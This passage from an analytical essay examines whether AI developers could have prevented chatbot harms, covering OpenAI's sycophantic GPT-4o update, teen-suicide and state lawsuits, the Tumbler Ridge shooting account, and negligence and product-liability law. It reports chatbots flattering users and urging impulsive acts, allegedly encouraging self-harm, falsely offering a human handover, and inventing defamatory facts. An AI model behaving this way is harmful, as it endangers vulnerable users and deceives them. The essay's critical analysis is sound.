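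Transcripts are more useful in a single case, because they show who raised the subject of suicide and how the chatbot responded. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several plaintiffs, says that ChatGPT led 15-year-old Mathias Habib, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. It also says that he had no history of mental illness and that the police found no family or emotional cause for his death. If a court accepts this, it will be hard to argue that he was already in crisis. But this account comes from the family's lawyers, and a teenager can be in trouble without anyone knowing.

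OpenAI may have better evidence than any court has seen. Before releasing a new version of a model, it runs an *A/B test*, giving that version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. If it assigns people at random, any later difference between the groups, such as in messages about self-harm, must come from the model or from chance. Such a test would be too small to measure suicides, but it could measure messages that set off a safety filter, which are much more common.

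### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. As well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually full account of how this happened.

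OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding answers that score well on several measures, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. For this update it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests that OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company had published guidelines instructing its models to avoid it. The mandatory safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI sided with the users over the testers and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong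 call".

The users' approval was poor evidence that the model was not flattering them, because people enjoy flattery. Suppose, using invented figures, that one update in ten is too flattering. Users like 90 percent of the flattering updates and 60 percent of the others, while testers have doubts about 60 percent of the flattering ones and 15 percent of the others. A good result with users then raises the chance that an update is too flattering from 10 to 14 percent. If the testers also have doubts, and the two signals are otherwise independent, the chance rises to 40 percent.

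The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI could have prevented the harm. The previous version worked and was already running, so if OpenAI had kept it for a few more weeks, users would have missed only the update's improvements. OpenAI could also have tested for sycophancy, and it started adding such tests to its release process after the rollback.

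It is harder to say why OpenAI didn't. A model that people like is good for business, and A/B tests of user approval roughly measure that benefit, while the harm from bad advice appears later and elsewhere. But OpenAI gave up that approval within days of seeing the problem, which a company interested only in engagement might not have done. By then, though, users were complaining publicly and the update had begun to hurt its reputation. The release looks like a mistake that OpenAI's incentives made more likely. The company's account doesn't mention revenue or competitors, so outsiders can't tell how much either mattered.

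Afterwards OpenAI promised to block a release over problems such as deception or an unhealthy personality, even if its metrics were good. It also planned to run an early test with volunteers and to announce small updates along with their known limitations. The plans were sensible, but OpenAI published them only four days after the rollback began, so they are evidence of its intentions and not of what it later did.

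### What the lawsuits say OpenAI knew

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their son Adam died by suicide at 16. They alleged that OpenAI's monitoring software had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, but that nothing ended the conversations. They also alleged that the company had cut short its safety tests to release GPT-4o sooner. OpenAI denied causing his death and said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

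If both statements are true, OpenAI's software repeatedly detected the danger, and the remaining question is what it should have done next. Around the time of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. That may well be a capability failure in the model, but a company doesn't need a better model to limit the length of a conversation or stop one after repeated warnings. Stopping might leave a desperate person with nobody to talk to, though, so it isn't obvious that this would always be safer.

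Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the complaints, which share long passages. The states allege that whistleblowers and others inside the company had given it reason to know its products were dangerous, and that it hurried from one model to the next without enough testing. They also allege that it broke a promise to devote more of its computing power to safety research, that users can easily bypass some of its safeguards, and that it did too little to find out which users were children. They say ChatGPT's flattery and imitation of human emotion served to increase engagement and make people dependent on it.

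The states suing OpenAI call the harms foreseeable, according to the Associated Press's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), but a company can foresee a harm without being able to prevent it. The allegations about testing and age checks are more useful for telling capability failures from incentive failures, because they concern steps that OpenAI could have taken. A court would still have to decide whether those steps would have helped the people concerned.

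The states may also win or lose without anyone settling that question. They are suing mainly under consumer protection laws, so much depends on whether OpenAI told the truth about its product. A company that exaggerated how safe its product was could lose even if it had done everything possible to make it safe, and a company that openly admitted to a fault it could have fixed inexpensively might win.

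The lawsuits may at least uncover internal records. In June 2026 New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of a group of states, according to Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026). The subpoena asks for documents on user engagement and retention, minors, and internal policies. Such records were the most informative evidence about Meta's scam advertisements.

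### OpenAI's reply and the order of events

OpenAI replied to the eight states that "no system can be perfect" and that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. It listed parental controls, break reminders and a version of the model suited to the user's age.

The first claim is true, but it would be true whether or not the company had tried hard. The second compares OpenAI with its competitors, and being ahead of lax competitors proves little. OpenAI is also not ahead in every respect. Character.AI announced in 2025 that it would stop minors from having open-ended conversations, while OpenAI still offers ChatGPT to teenagers. But many teenagers use ChatGPT for homework, so both they and OpenAI would lose more from such a ban.

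The dates of the protections give some idea of what prompted them.

| Date | Pressure on the companies | New protection |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character.AI over her son's death | |
| December 2024 | Two parents in Texas sue Character.AI | |
| May 2025 | A judge lets most of Garcia's claims go ahead | |
| August 2025 | 44 attorneys general warn OpenAI and others; the Raines sue OpenAI | OpenAI: break reminders, before both |
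| September 2025 | A family in Colorado sues Character.AI | OpenAI: parental controls |
| October 2025 | California passes a law on companion chatbots | Character.AI: announces limits for under-18s |
| January 2026 | California's law takes effect; Kentucky sues Character.AI | OpenAI: software that estimates users' ages |
| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI; New York sends its subpoena | |
| August 2026 | Meta settles with nearly every state over harm to children | OpenAI: ChatGPT for Teens |
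| October 2026 | Eight more states sue OpenAI | |

The attorneys general sent their letter of 25 August 2025 to a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. It concerned chatbots that had sexual conversations with children, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025). OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the letter and the Raines' lawsuit. Many other online services already had parental controls, so OpenAI could almost certainly have introduced them earlier.

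Technical difficulty more plausibly explains the delay in releasing software that guesses a user's age. The software has to infer age from how people write and behave, and a mistake either leaves a child unprotected or treats an adult as a child. OpenAI may have needed months to build it, like Developer C in the earlier example.

The order of events is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Prosecutors, families and legislators put pressure on these companies so often that almost any new feature would have come a few weeks after a lawsuit or a letter. OpenAI also released break reminders before the Raines sued, and ChatGPT for Teens before the eight states did. Florida's lawsuit and New York's subpoena came about two months before ChatGPT for Teens, but OpenAI may have started developing the product long before then.

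All the incidents in the eight states' complaints may date from before ChatGPT for Teens, as the Associated Press points out, so they may provide little evidence about the current product. The states doubt that ChatGPT for Teens is any safer. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, reported in October that some of the product's protections don't work as intended, and urged OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until it could offer teenagers a safe product.

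### Character.AI and users under 18

Kentucky sued Character.AI on 8 January 2026, becoming the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Much of the detail was secret until October, when the state filed an unredacted version of the complaint. Horwitz (2026), in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*, reports that it contains several conversations from 2025 in which, according to the state, chatbots told users, at least some of them children, to starve or injure themselves. In March 2025 one user complained to the company's help centre that a chatbot had mocked them as mentally ill and told them to jump off a bridge.

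It is unclear how these conversations came about, and people sometimes provoke a chatbot on purpose. One email to a help centre also proves only that the company had heard of one conversation. The company had much clearer warning from Garcia's lawsuit over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She sued in October 2024, so the company had known of the alleged danger for about five months when the email arrived.

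Kentucky argues that the founders knew much earlier. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas had been leading engineers on LaMDA, a conversational model that Google decided not to release, citing unresolved safety concerns. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the two launched Character.AI in September 2022 before completing safety work they had endorsed that February. It quotes an interview in which Shazeer explained Google's caution as a matter of "how much you're risking versus how much you have to gain". He thought a start-up could move faster and wanted to "launch as fast as we can".

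This is good evidence about incentives, because two companies had similar technology and some of the same engineers, and the one with an established business to protect held back. It also shows that a company could withhold the product, but not that anyone knew how to make it safe.

Kentucky gets the dates wrong in part of its argument. The state says Google decided against releasing LaMDA after an engineer claimed in June 2022 that the model was sentient, and that Shazeer and De Freitas left "despite that knowledge" to found their company. But the state also says they founded it in 2021, so the controversy could not have influenced their decision to leave, though it could have influenced their decision to launch.

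On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 24 November. The announcement came a year after Garcia sued and five months after a judge let most of her claims proceed. The company could apply the rule to users who had given their real age without any new technology, and it did so in under four weeks. It could surely have done the same in late 2024. If the chats were doing as much harm as the plaintiffs say, the delay looks like an incentive failure, because the company stood to lose young users by ending the chats.

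Children who lie about their age are a harder problem. Kentucky alleges that they can still enter open-ended chats by giving a false birth date, despite the company's claim to check ages. Better checks, such as asking for identity documents, cost money and make every adult hand over private information. Kentucky also objects that under-18s can still use the Stories feature, which it says can depict explicit relationships and violence.

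Ending the chats did not fix the chatbots, which still talk to adults. After Character.AI added tools for people in crisis, Oberoi (2026) tried to reproduce the behaviour alleged in the complaint and could not (*Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*). This is a little reassuring, but one reporter's test would probably miss a rare fault. Kentucky says Character.AI has over 20 million monthly users, so a fault affecting one in 10,000 would reach over 2,000 people a month.

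Character.AI has promised to "continue to defend our technology and our commitment to user safety", according to WKMS (2026). It settled with Garcia and several other families, and the court dismissed Garcia's case for good in October 2026. The settlement ended her lawyers' chance to demand the company's internal documents in the case. In the company's bankruptcy, 40 attorneys general objected that its limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

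### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people, six of them under 14, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. According to CP24 (2026), OpenAI confirmed that its staff had considered telling the police but decided that the conversations did not justify it.

Israel National News, summarising The Wall Street Journal, reports that the user described scenes of gun violence over several days and set off automated alerts. About a dozen employees discussed the account, and some wanted to tell the Canadian authorities, but the company's leaders declined. Detection therefore worked for this account, since the software flagged it and people read the conversations and took them seriously.

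OpenAI's rule for contacting the police kept it from acting. The Standard quotes the rule as requiring a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others". According to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by a law firm that wants OpenAI to disclose more, the risk had to be both imminent and credible. If a credible plan was enough, OpenAI's leaders must have judged that this one was not credible. If the plan also had to be imminent, they may have been right that it wasn't, since the attack was months away. If the rule does require imminence, OpenAI will not report most of the people its software flags early.

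When OpenAI decides whether to report a user to the police, it has to weigh the same two kinds of mistake as Meta does when it decides which advertisers to ban. Suppose reporting a future attacker would prevent, on average, 1,000 times as much harm as sending the police to a harmless person would cause, even though the police might not act on the report. OpenAI should then report anyone whose chance of attacking is above about 0.1 percent. Among users right at that threshold, the police would visit roughly 1,000 harmless people for every attacker. Many would be teenagers with violent fantasies or people writing fiction, and other users might stop confiding in a chatbot that could have helped them.

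OpenAI gave a reason of this kind when it told the Globe and Mail that referring users to the police too often could distress a young person if officers arrived unannounced. That risk is real, and it would be unfair to treat it as only an excuse. But OpenAI also loses customers if people fear that it will report them, while the victims of an attack may never have used ChatGPT. We would therefore expect OpenAI to set the threshold for reporting somewhat too high. Privacy does not seem to have forbidden a report either, since OpenAI's own rule allowed one in a serious enough case.

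CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, says the shooter kept using ChatGPT through other accounts after the ban. Stopping a banned user from returning is partly a technical problem, because email addresses are easy to replace. But by closing the account and telling nobody, OpenAI lost its best chance to see whether the danger was growing. It could have watched for new accounts from the shooter, or at least asked the police whether they already knew of the shooter.

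British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on 21 September 2026, claiming that a single call to the police could have prevented the shooting (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). A call might have prevented it, depending on what the police would have found and what they could lawfully have done seven months before the attack. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Without it, an outsider cannot judge whether OpenAI's leaders applied their rule reasonably. Judging whether the rule itself was good would also require knowing how many similar accounts OpenAI had decided not to report, and what their owners went on to do.

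| Case | What the tests find | Strength of the evidence | Missing record that could change the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI could have kept the old version or tested for sycophancy; its reliance on users' approval made the mistake more likely | Strong that it could have prevented the release; moderate on the reason; weak on injuries | Safety-filter data for both groups in the A/B test; notes of the release decision |
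| Raine | If the allegations are true, detection worked and the response did not | Moderate on detection; weak on causation until a court hears the case | Full transcripts; tests of ending or limiting long conversations |
| Eight state suits, October 2026 | OpenAI could probably have offered parental controls earlier; age estimation may have needed time | Strong for parental controls; weak for the broader claims | Proposals for protections that managers delayed or rejected, with their costs |
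| Character.AI and minors | The company could have closed open-ended chats to self-declared minors about a year earlier; children who lie about their age are a harder problem | Strong that it could have acted; moderate on incentives; weak on causation | Estimates of the users and income it would lose; earlier complaints to its help centre |
| Tumbler Ridge, first account | Detection worked; the rule for telling the police, or the way leaders applied it, prevented a report | Strong on detection; weak on whether a report would have stopped the attack | The chat history; the outcomes of similar accounts; what the police could have done |
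| Tumbler Ridge, later accounts | OpenAI failed to keep a banned user out, perhaps partly for technical reasons | Weak | When the accounts opened, and what linked them to the first |

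## How courts decide whether a harm could have been prevented

British Columbia's claim over the Tumbler Ridge shooting depends on whether OpenAI should have called the police, and a court may have to decide that long after the event, from incomplete records. Judges have faced similar questions for a century, mostly about boats, cars and machinery. They usually apply the standard of *negligence*, under which a defendant is liable only for harm that reasonable precautions would have prevented. A court that applies it well will hold a company liable for an incentive failure but not for a capability failure.

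### The Hand formula

On 4 January 1944, a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor after men from a tug adjusted her ropes badly. She drifted into a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in her, and she sank with her cargo of flour. Nobody noticed the leak in time because the barge's attendant had gone ashore the previous evening.

In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly at fault for the attendant's absence. He wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability P that the barge would break away, the loss L if she did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who omits a precaution is at fault if

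B < P × L.

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He reasoned that the harbour was crowded in wartime and tugs were constantly moving barges, so it was fair to expect an attendant on board during working hours. He also counted the attendant's loss of freedom as a burden, since the barge "must not be the bargee's prison".

Suppose that a company's AI agent has a 2 percent chance each year of deleting a customer's records, which would do $5 million in damage. The expected harm, P × L, is $100,000 a year. A confirmation step would prevent half of these accidents and cost $20,000 a year, so the company is negligent if it leaves the step out. A second precaution would prevent the other half for $60,000 a year, which is $10,000 more than it saves, even though the two together cost $80,000 and prevent $100,000 in harm. A court should therefore compare the cost of each precaution with the additional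 harm it prevents.

The formula counts the whole loss, whoever suffers it, so a company must do what it would choose to do if it bore the entire loss itself (s = 1 in the earlier model). By this test, Developer A, which had a good fix, was negligent, and Developer B, whose fix barely worked, was not.

Courts have to estimate these quantities, and they can err in either direction. A court would excuse an incentive failure if it counted as a burden all the revenue Meta expected to lose by verifying advertisers, including revenue from scammers. On the other hand, jurors know that the accident happened, which tends to make it seem more likely than it did beforehand, so they may blame a developer for missing a danger nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

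A court must also find that the precaution would have prevented the harm. Hand thought the men from the tug would have ignored the attendant's protests about the ropes, so the owner recovered in full for the collision. But an attendant could have found the leak and called the tugs, which had pumps, so the owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking. British Columbia faces the same difficulty of showing what the police would have done if OpenAI had called them.

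### The tugs without radios

Companies accused of negligence often answer that they did what everyone in their industry does. Hand (1932) dealt with that answer in *The T.J. Hooper*, 15 years before the *Anna C* case. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. The weather bureau broadcast a forecast of strong winds on the evening of 8 March, but neither tug received it, because the only radios on board belonged to the masters and did not work. The tugs sailed past a safe harbour, and two barges sank in the gale that followed.

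Only one towing company supplied its tugs with radios. Hand held the two tugs at fault anyway, because an industry "never may set its own tests". He had good evidence for this ruling. Four other tows had taken shelter that afternoon, partly because of a morning forecast that was milder than the evening one, and the master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have taken shelter too if he had heard the evening forecast.

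Hand's evidence about cost is weaker. He wrote that a suitable radio "can now be got at small cost", but he was writing four years after the barges sank, and the relevant price was the one in March 1928. The masters' own sets prove that radios existed then, but not that a cheap one would have worked reliably on a tug. Courts will often hear AI cases years after the harm too, and a safeguard that is routine by the trial may not have existed when the company needed it.

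Industry custom cannot establish what was possible, because an industry that can pass its losses to others may neglect even a cheap precaution. If some firms use a precaution, it is at least possible. Hand went further and said that those firms "were right, and the others too slack". That was probably true of radios, but it is not a safe general rule, because an early adopter may be spending too much or may have an easier problem than its rivals.

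A Georgia court gave industry practice more weight in *Walters v. OpenAI*. The ABA Journal reports that in 2023 ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled from a gun-rights charity, and Walters sued for defamation. According to the law firm Benesch, OpenAI's expert testified that the company "leads the AI industry" in trying to reduce such errors. The judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that a company as dominant as OpenAI in effect sets the industry standard it has to meet.

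If the whole industry is lax, a court that reasons this way will mistake an incentive failure for a capability failure. But the judge had little choice on the evidence, because Walters did not rebut the expert or show what a reasonable publisher would have done. He also conceded that he suffered no actual damages. A plaintiff today could cite the research on rewarding models for admitting ignorance, although it appeared two years after ChatGPT's mistake about Walters.

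Walters also argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a system that it knew would make things up. The judge answered that this would make OpenAI liable for every error "no matter the care it took", which is strict liability, not negligence. That is fair to a developer that can't fully fix the problem, but it means that negligence law rarely applies to the decision to release a system. To show that a company should not have released a chatbot at all, a plaintiff would have to weigh all the chatbot's harms against its value to everyone who uses it.

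### Alternative designs for a trained model

A person harmed by a product can also sue over its design. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of American law, calls a design defective if a *reasonable alternative design* would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Many states require the plaintiff to prove that such a design existed, such as a car with its fuel tank in a safer position. Several things could count as the alternative design for a trained model.

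| Proposed alternative | Evidence that it was available | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A filter | A rival's filter, or a prototype that worked on similar requests | It may block harmless requests, and attackers adapt |
| A different training run | An earlier version of the model, or a rival's model | Nobody can be sure how a new run will turn out |
| Narrower permissions for an agent | Settings that the company or a rival already offers | The product becomes less useful |
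| An age limit | Limits on similar services | Children lie about their age, and checks intrude on adults |
| No release | The company can always withhold a product | Courts usually do not accept it as a design |

It is hardest to prove that a different training run would have prevented the harm, because a plaintiff cannot retrain a leading model for a trial. Even Anthropic did not get the behaviour it wanted from Mythos 5. An earlier version of the same model is much better evidence because it has already been built and used. When OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, it restored a version that millions of people had been using the week before.

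Some alternatives need no advance in technology. McGuireWoods (2025) describes a suit by the parents of Zane Shamblin, who allege that ChatGPT displayed a message about handing him over to a human when it could not do so. If that is true, OpenAI could have trained the model not to make the offer, or at least tried to filter it out.

Courts usually reject "no release" as an alternative design, much as they would not accept a car as an alternative design for a motorcycle. The *Restatement* allows for an exception when a product is so dangerous and of so little value that no reasonable person would sell it. That would be hard to show for a general chatbot, but perhaps not for a tool made to undress people in photographs.

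Plaintiffs can, however, challenge *how* a company released its product. In the earlier example of an email agent, the version that asks before sending anything prevented $30 million in harm and gave up $10 million in benefits. That version would be a strong candidate for a reasonable alternative design, even though it did not fix prompt injection.

The requirement protects developers from liability for problems that nobody can solve. It also protects a developer whose managers rejected a good fix that its engineers had built, if the plaintiff never finds out about it. California reduces this danger by giving plaintiffs another way to make their case. Once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company, which has the records, must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

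California juries can also find a design defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The Raines use this test in their suit against OpenAI, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Plaintiffs using this test don't have to show that an alternative design existed, so a company can be liable for a capability failure. For example, many consumers might expect a chatbot never to invent a fact, but no developer knows how to guarantee that.

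### Whether a chatbot is a product

Product liability traditionally covers products, not services, so OpenAI has a good reason to call ChatGPT a "software based service". The National Law Review reports that it did so in the California cases. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company has also asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing in part that ChatGPT is not a product.

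In the main ruling so far, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Anne Conway decided in May 2025 that the Character.AI app could be a product for the purposes of a product liability claim (Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* (2025)). Garcia's claims concerned particular features of the app's design. The company had also argued that the First Amendment barred the suit, but the judge was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech, according to the Daily Journal.

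No higher court reviewed her decision, because she refused to allow an early appeal and the parties later settled. Bernard and Hendrix point out that nine state courts are now set to consider many of the same claims against OpenAI. Those courts may well disagree with one another.

A filter costs the same and works equally well whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, so the classification has almost nothing to do with whether OpenAI could have prevented a harm. But if courts decide ChatGPT is a service, plaintiffs will lose their design-defect claims, including those about incentive failures, though they can still sue for negligence.

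### Section 230 and AI output

Section 230, which covers what other people post, is similarly flawed as a test of preventability. The court asks who created the content, so a platform that could have removed a scam for a few cents may still win.

Chatbots write their own answers, which makes the defence harder to use. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the Daily Journal that the defence does not apply to ChatGPT because OpenAI is the publisher of the output. Character.AI did not raise it in Garcia's case, according to Fortune (2025).

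The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) finds that courts have mostly let lawsuits over chatbots proceed on ordinary grounds, such as negligent design, without discussing Section 230. Stan's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (2026) therefore seems to overstate the rulings when it reports that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots. In August, the law firm Crowell's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) still described whether Section 230 protects chatbots as an open question.

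Crowell's review also describes cases in which platforms used AI on other people's content. A federal court in California held that X kept its protection when it used AI to moderate posts. But in two cases about advertising on Meta, *Forrest* and *Bouck*, the same court found that a company whose AI tools enhance or rewrite advertisements may have contributed too much to them to claim protection. Whether a company contributed too much is a question of fact, so evidence about how the tools work may decide these cases.

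### The defence that the AI acted by itself

A developer might also argue that nobody at the company chose the harmful act. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) worry that an AI's independence can shield the people behind it. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy large amounts of protected material. The user did not ask for the copying, the developer did not know about it, and no one can sue an agent.

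Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was partly at fault.

Under AB 316, a developer can therefore still raise a capability defence, arguing that it took every reasonable precaution and that no known method would have stopped the agent. But it might also recast the autonomy argument as one about foreseeability, by saying that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. A court that accepts this too easily would excuse a company that chose not to test its agents.

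In the Florida State University litigation, OpenAI says it could not have known what the shooter planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Records can help check this. If OpenAI's software flagged the conversations, as it did with the Tumbler Ridge account, the company had at least some warning. If it did not, the court would have to ask whether a reasonable filter would have flagged them.

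### Evidence obtained through lawsuits

Before an American civil trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its staff under oath. This process, called *discovery*, can give an outsider the kind of records that leaked from Meta.

A plaintiff usually has to survive a motion to dismiss first. At that stage the judge assumes the factual allegations are true, so rulings such as *Garcia* and *Bouck* are not evidence that a company could have prevented the harm. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) makes this point about *Bouck*, but adds that the ruling may make it easier for other plaintiffs to reach discovery.

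*Starbuck v. Google* shows how little evidence a plaintiff may need before discovery. The activist Robby Starbuck says that Google's chatbot falsely accused him of sexual assault, and that Google deliberately built a bias against him into the model. His source for the second claim is the chatbot. This is poor evidence, since a model that invents facts about a person can also invent facts about its own design. But Claims Journal (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Delaware judge would not disregard the theory "in the absence of any discovery". Google's training records would be much better evidence of whether the theory is true.

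Companies have also lost a way to delay discovery. Meta tried to appeal at once when a trial judge denied it Section 230 protection in litigation over social media addiction. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeals in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Nguyen, 2026). According to Axios' *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits* (2026), the court held that the section is a defence against liability, not an immunity from suit. A company that would eventually win under Section 230 may therefore have to hand over its documents first.

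Crowell's review advises platforms to document their guardrails against false output, and Quinn Emanuel warns that a company's current record-keeping may affect its future liability. A company that follows this advice will have a file describing careful safety work whether or not it tried very hard, so the file is only weak evidence of how hard it tried. An email in which a manager turns down a cheap fix is much stronger evidence, because the company had no reason to invent it.

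### Repairs made after the harm

Some of the best evidence that a company could have prevented a harm is a fix it made soon afterwards. But if a company takes a step that would have made an earlier injury less likely, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars plaintiffs in American federal courts from using that step to prove negligence, a defective design or the need for a warning.

The rule's main purpose is to avoid discouraging repairs. A company that expects a jury to treat each new safeguard as an admission of fault may delay adding one, and more people will be hurt in the meantime. A repair is also weak evidence of fault, since the company may have learned of the danger only from the accident.

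But a court may admit the repair for other purposes, such as proving that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes it. Suppose a teenager harmed in early 2025 sues Character.AI in federal court. If the company says it could not have ended open-ended chats for declared minors, the plaintiff can answer that it did so that November. If the company concedes that it could have, the judge will probably keep the change from the jury, and the parties will argue instead about whether ending the chats earlier would have been worth the cost.

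A company that falsely claims in court that it could not have prevented a harm risks having the evidence against that claim admitted. If the company instead concedes that prevention was feasible, the jury may never learn how quickly and cheaply it acted once it faced pressure, and may mistake an incentive failure for a difficult judgement that went wrong.

The rule has limits that matter for AI. It covers only steps taken after the plaintiff's own injury, so someone harmed in 2026 can point to what a company changed in 2025. Plaintiffs can also demand evidence of later changes in discovery, because the rule restricts only what a jury hears. Many of the chatbot suits are in state courts, which have their own rules. California's supreme court held in 1974 that the state's version does not apply to strict product liability claims. The rule also doesn't stop regulators, journalists and researchers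 from using later repairs as evidence.

### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under a 1985 directive, but according to the new directive's preamble, a substantial software update counts as placing the product on the market again. A chatbot launched in 2024 could come under the new rules if it is substantially updated after that date.

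Member states have until the same date to write the directive into their own law. If a country misses that deadline, victims there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. They have to rely on existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

The directive lists software as a product, a point still disputed in America, and its preamble includes AI systems. Free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt. The victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The damage can be death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or the loss of property or personal data. Financial loss or invasion of privacy is not enough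 by itself, so many victims of scams and of Grok's images would have to rely on other laws.

Victims also get help with evidence. If their claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence while protecting its trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

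The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The presumptions make it harder to hide an incentive failure behind missing records, but they could also apply to a small developer that kept poor records and had nothing to hide.

A company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so, as in *The T.J. Hooper*, following industry practice is no excuse. The defence does not cover a known defect merely because nobody could have fixed it, so it does not excuse every capability failure. Developers have known about prompt injection for years, so they could not use the defence for it even though no complete fix exists. They would have to argue instead that an agent that sometimes follows instructions in a stranger's email is as safe as people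 are entitled to expect.

The defence may matter more for dangerous capabilities that go undetected before release, a possibility Bengio and colleagues raise. A developer might truthfully say that no available test would have revealed the defect. But under the directive, it also matters what people could have discovered while the company still controlled the product. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers keeps control of it, so it will probably lose the defence once the defect shows up in use.

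Member states can also deny the defence in some circumstances, and Finland and Luxembourg did so under the 1985 directive. A developer in such a country might have to pay for a defect that nobody had known how to find.

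## Accountability rules when the cause stays uncertain

Under *strict liability*, a developer pays for the harm its product causes, whether or not it took reasonable precautions. This seems unfair when nobody could have found the defect, but it spares the court from having to work out, years later and from incomplete records, whether the developer could have prevented the harm at a reasonable cost. A negligence case requires an answer to that question, and the court often cannot give one. Under strict liability, the court must still decide whether the product caused the harm and how large the loss was. But it can leave open whether the harm was a capability failure or an incentive failure, because the developer, which knows much more about its own abilities, has to decide whether to fix the product, withhold it or research a fix.

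### What each rule makes developers do

In the earlier example, four developers each had a product expected to cause $100 million in harm. A had a good fix, B had a poor one, C could develop a fix in two years, and D could only withdraw its product. The table shows what each developer does under three rules, assuming a court in a negligence case knows all the costs but considers only fixes that already exist.

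| Developer | No liability | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Does nothing | Installs the fix; harm falls to $20 million | Installs the fix; harm falls to $20 million |
| B | Does nothing | Does nothing | Pays for the harm, or withdraws if the product earns it less than $100 million |
| C | Does nothing | Does nothing | Starts research; harm falls to $20 million after two years |
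| D | Does nothing | Does nothing | Withdraws the product, giving up $40 million in profit |

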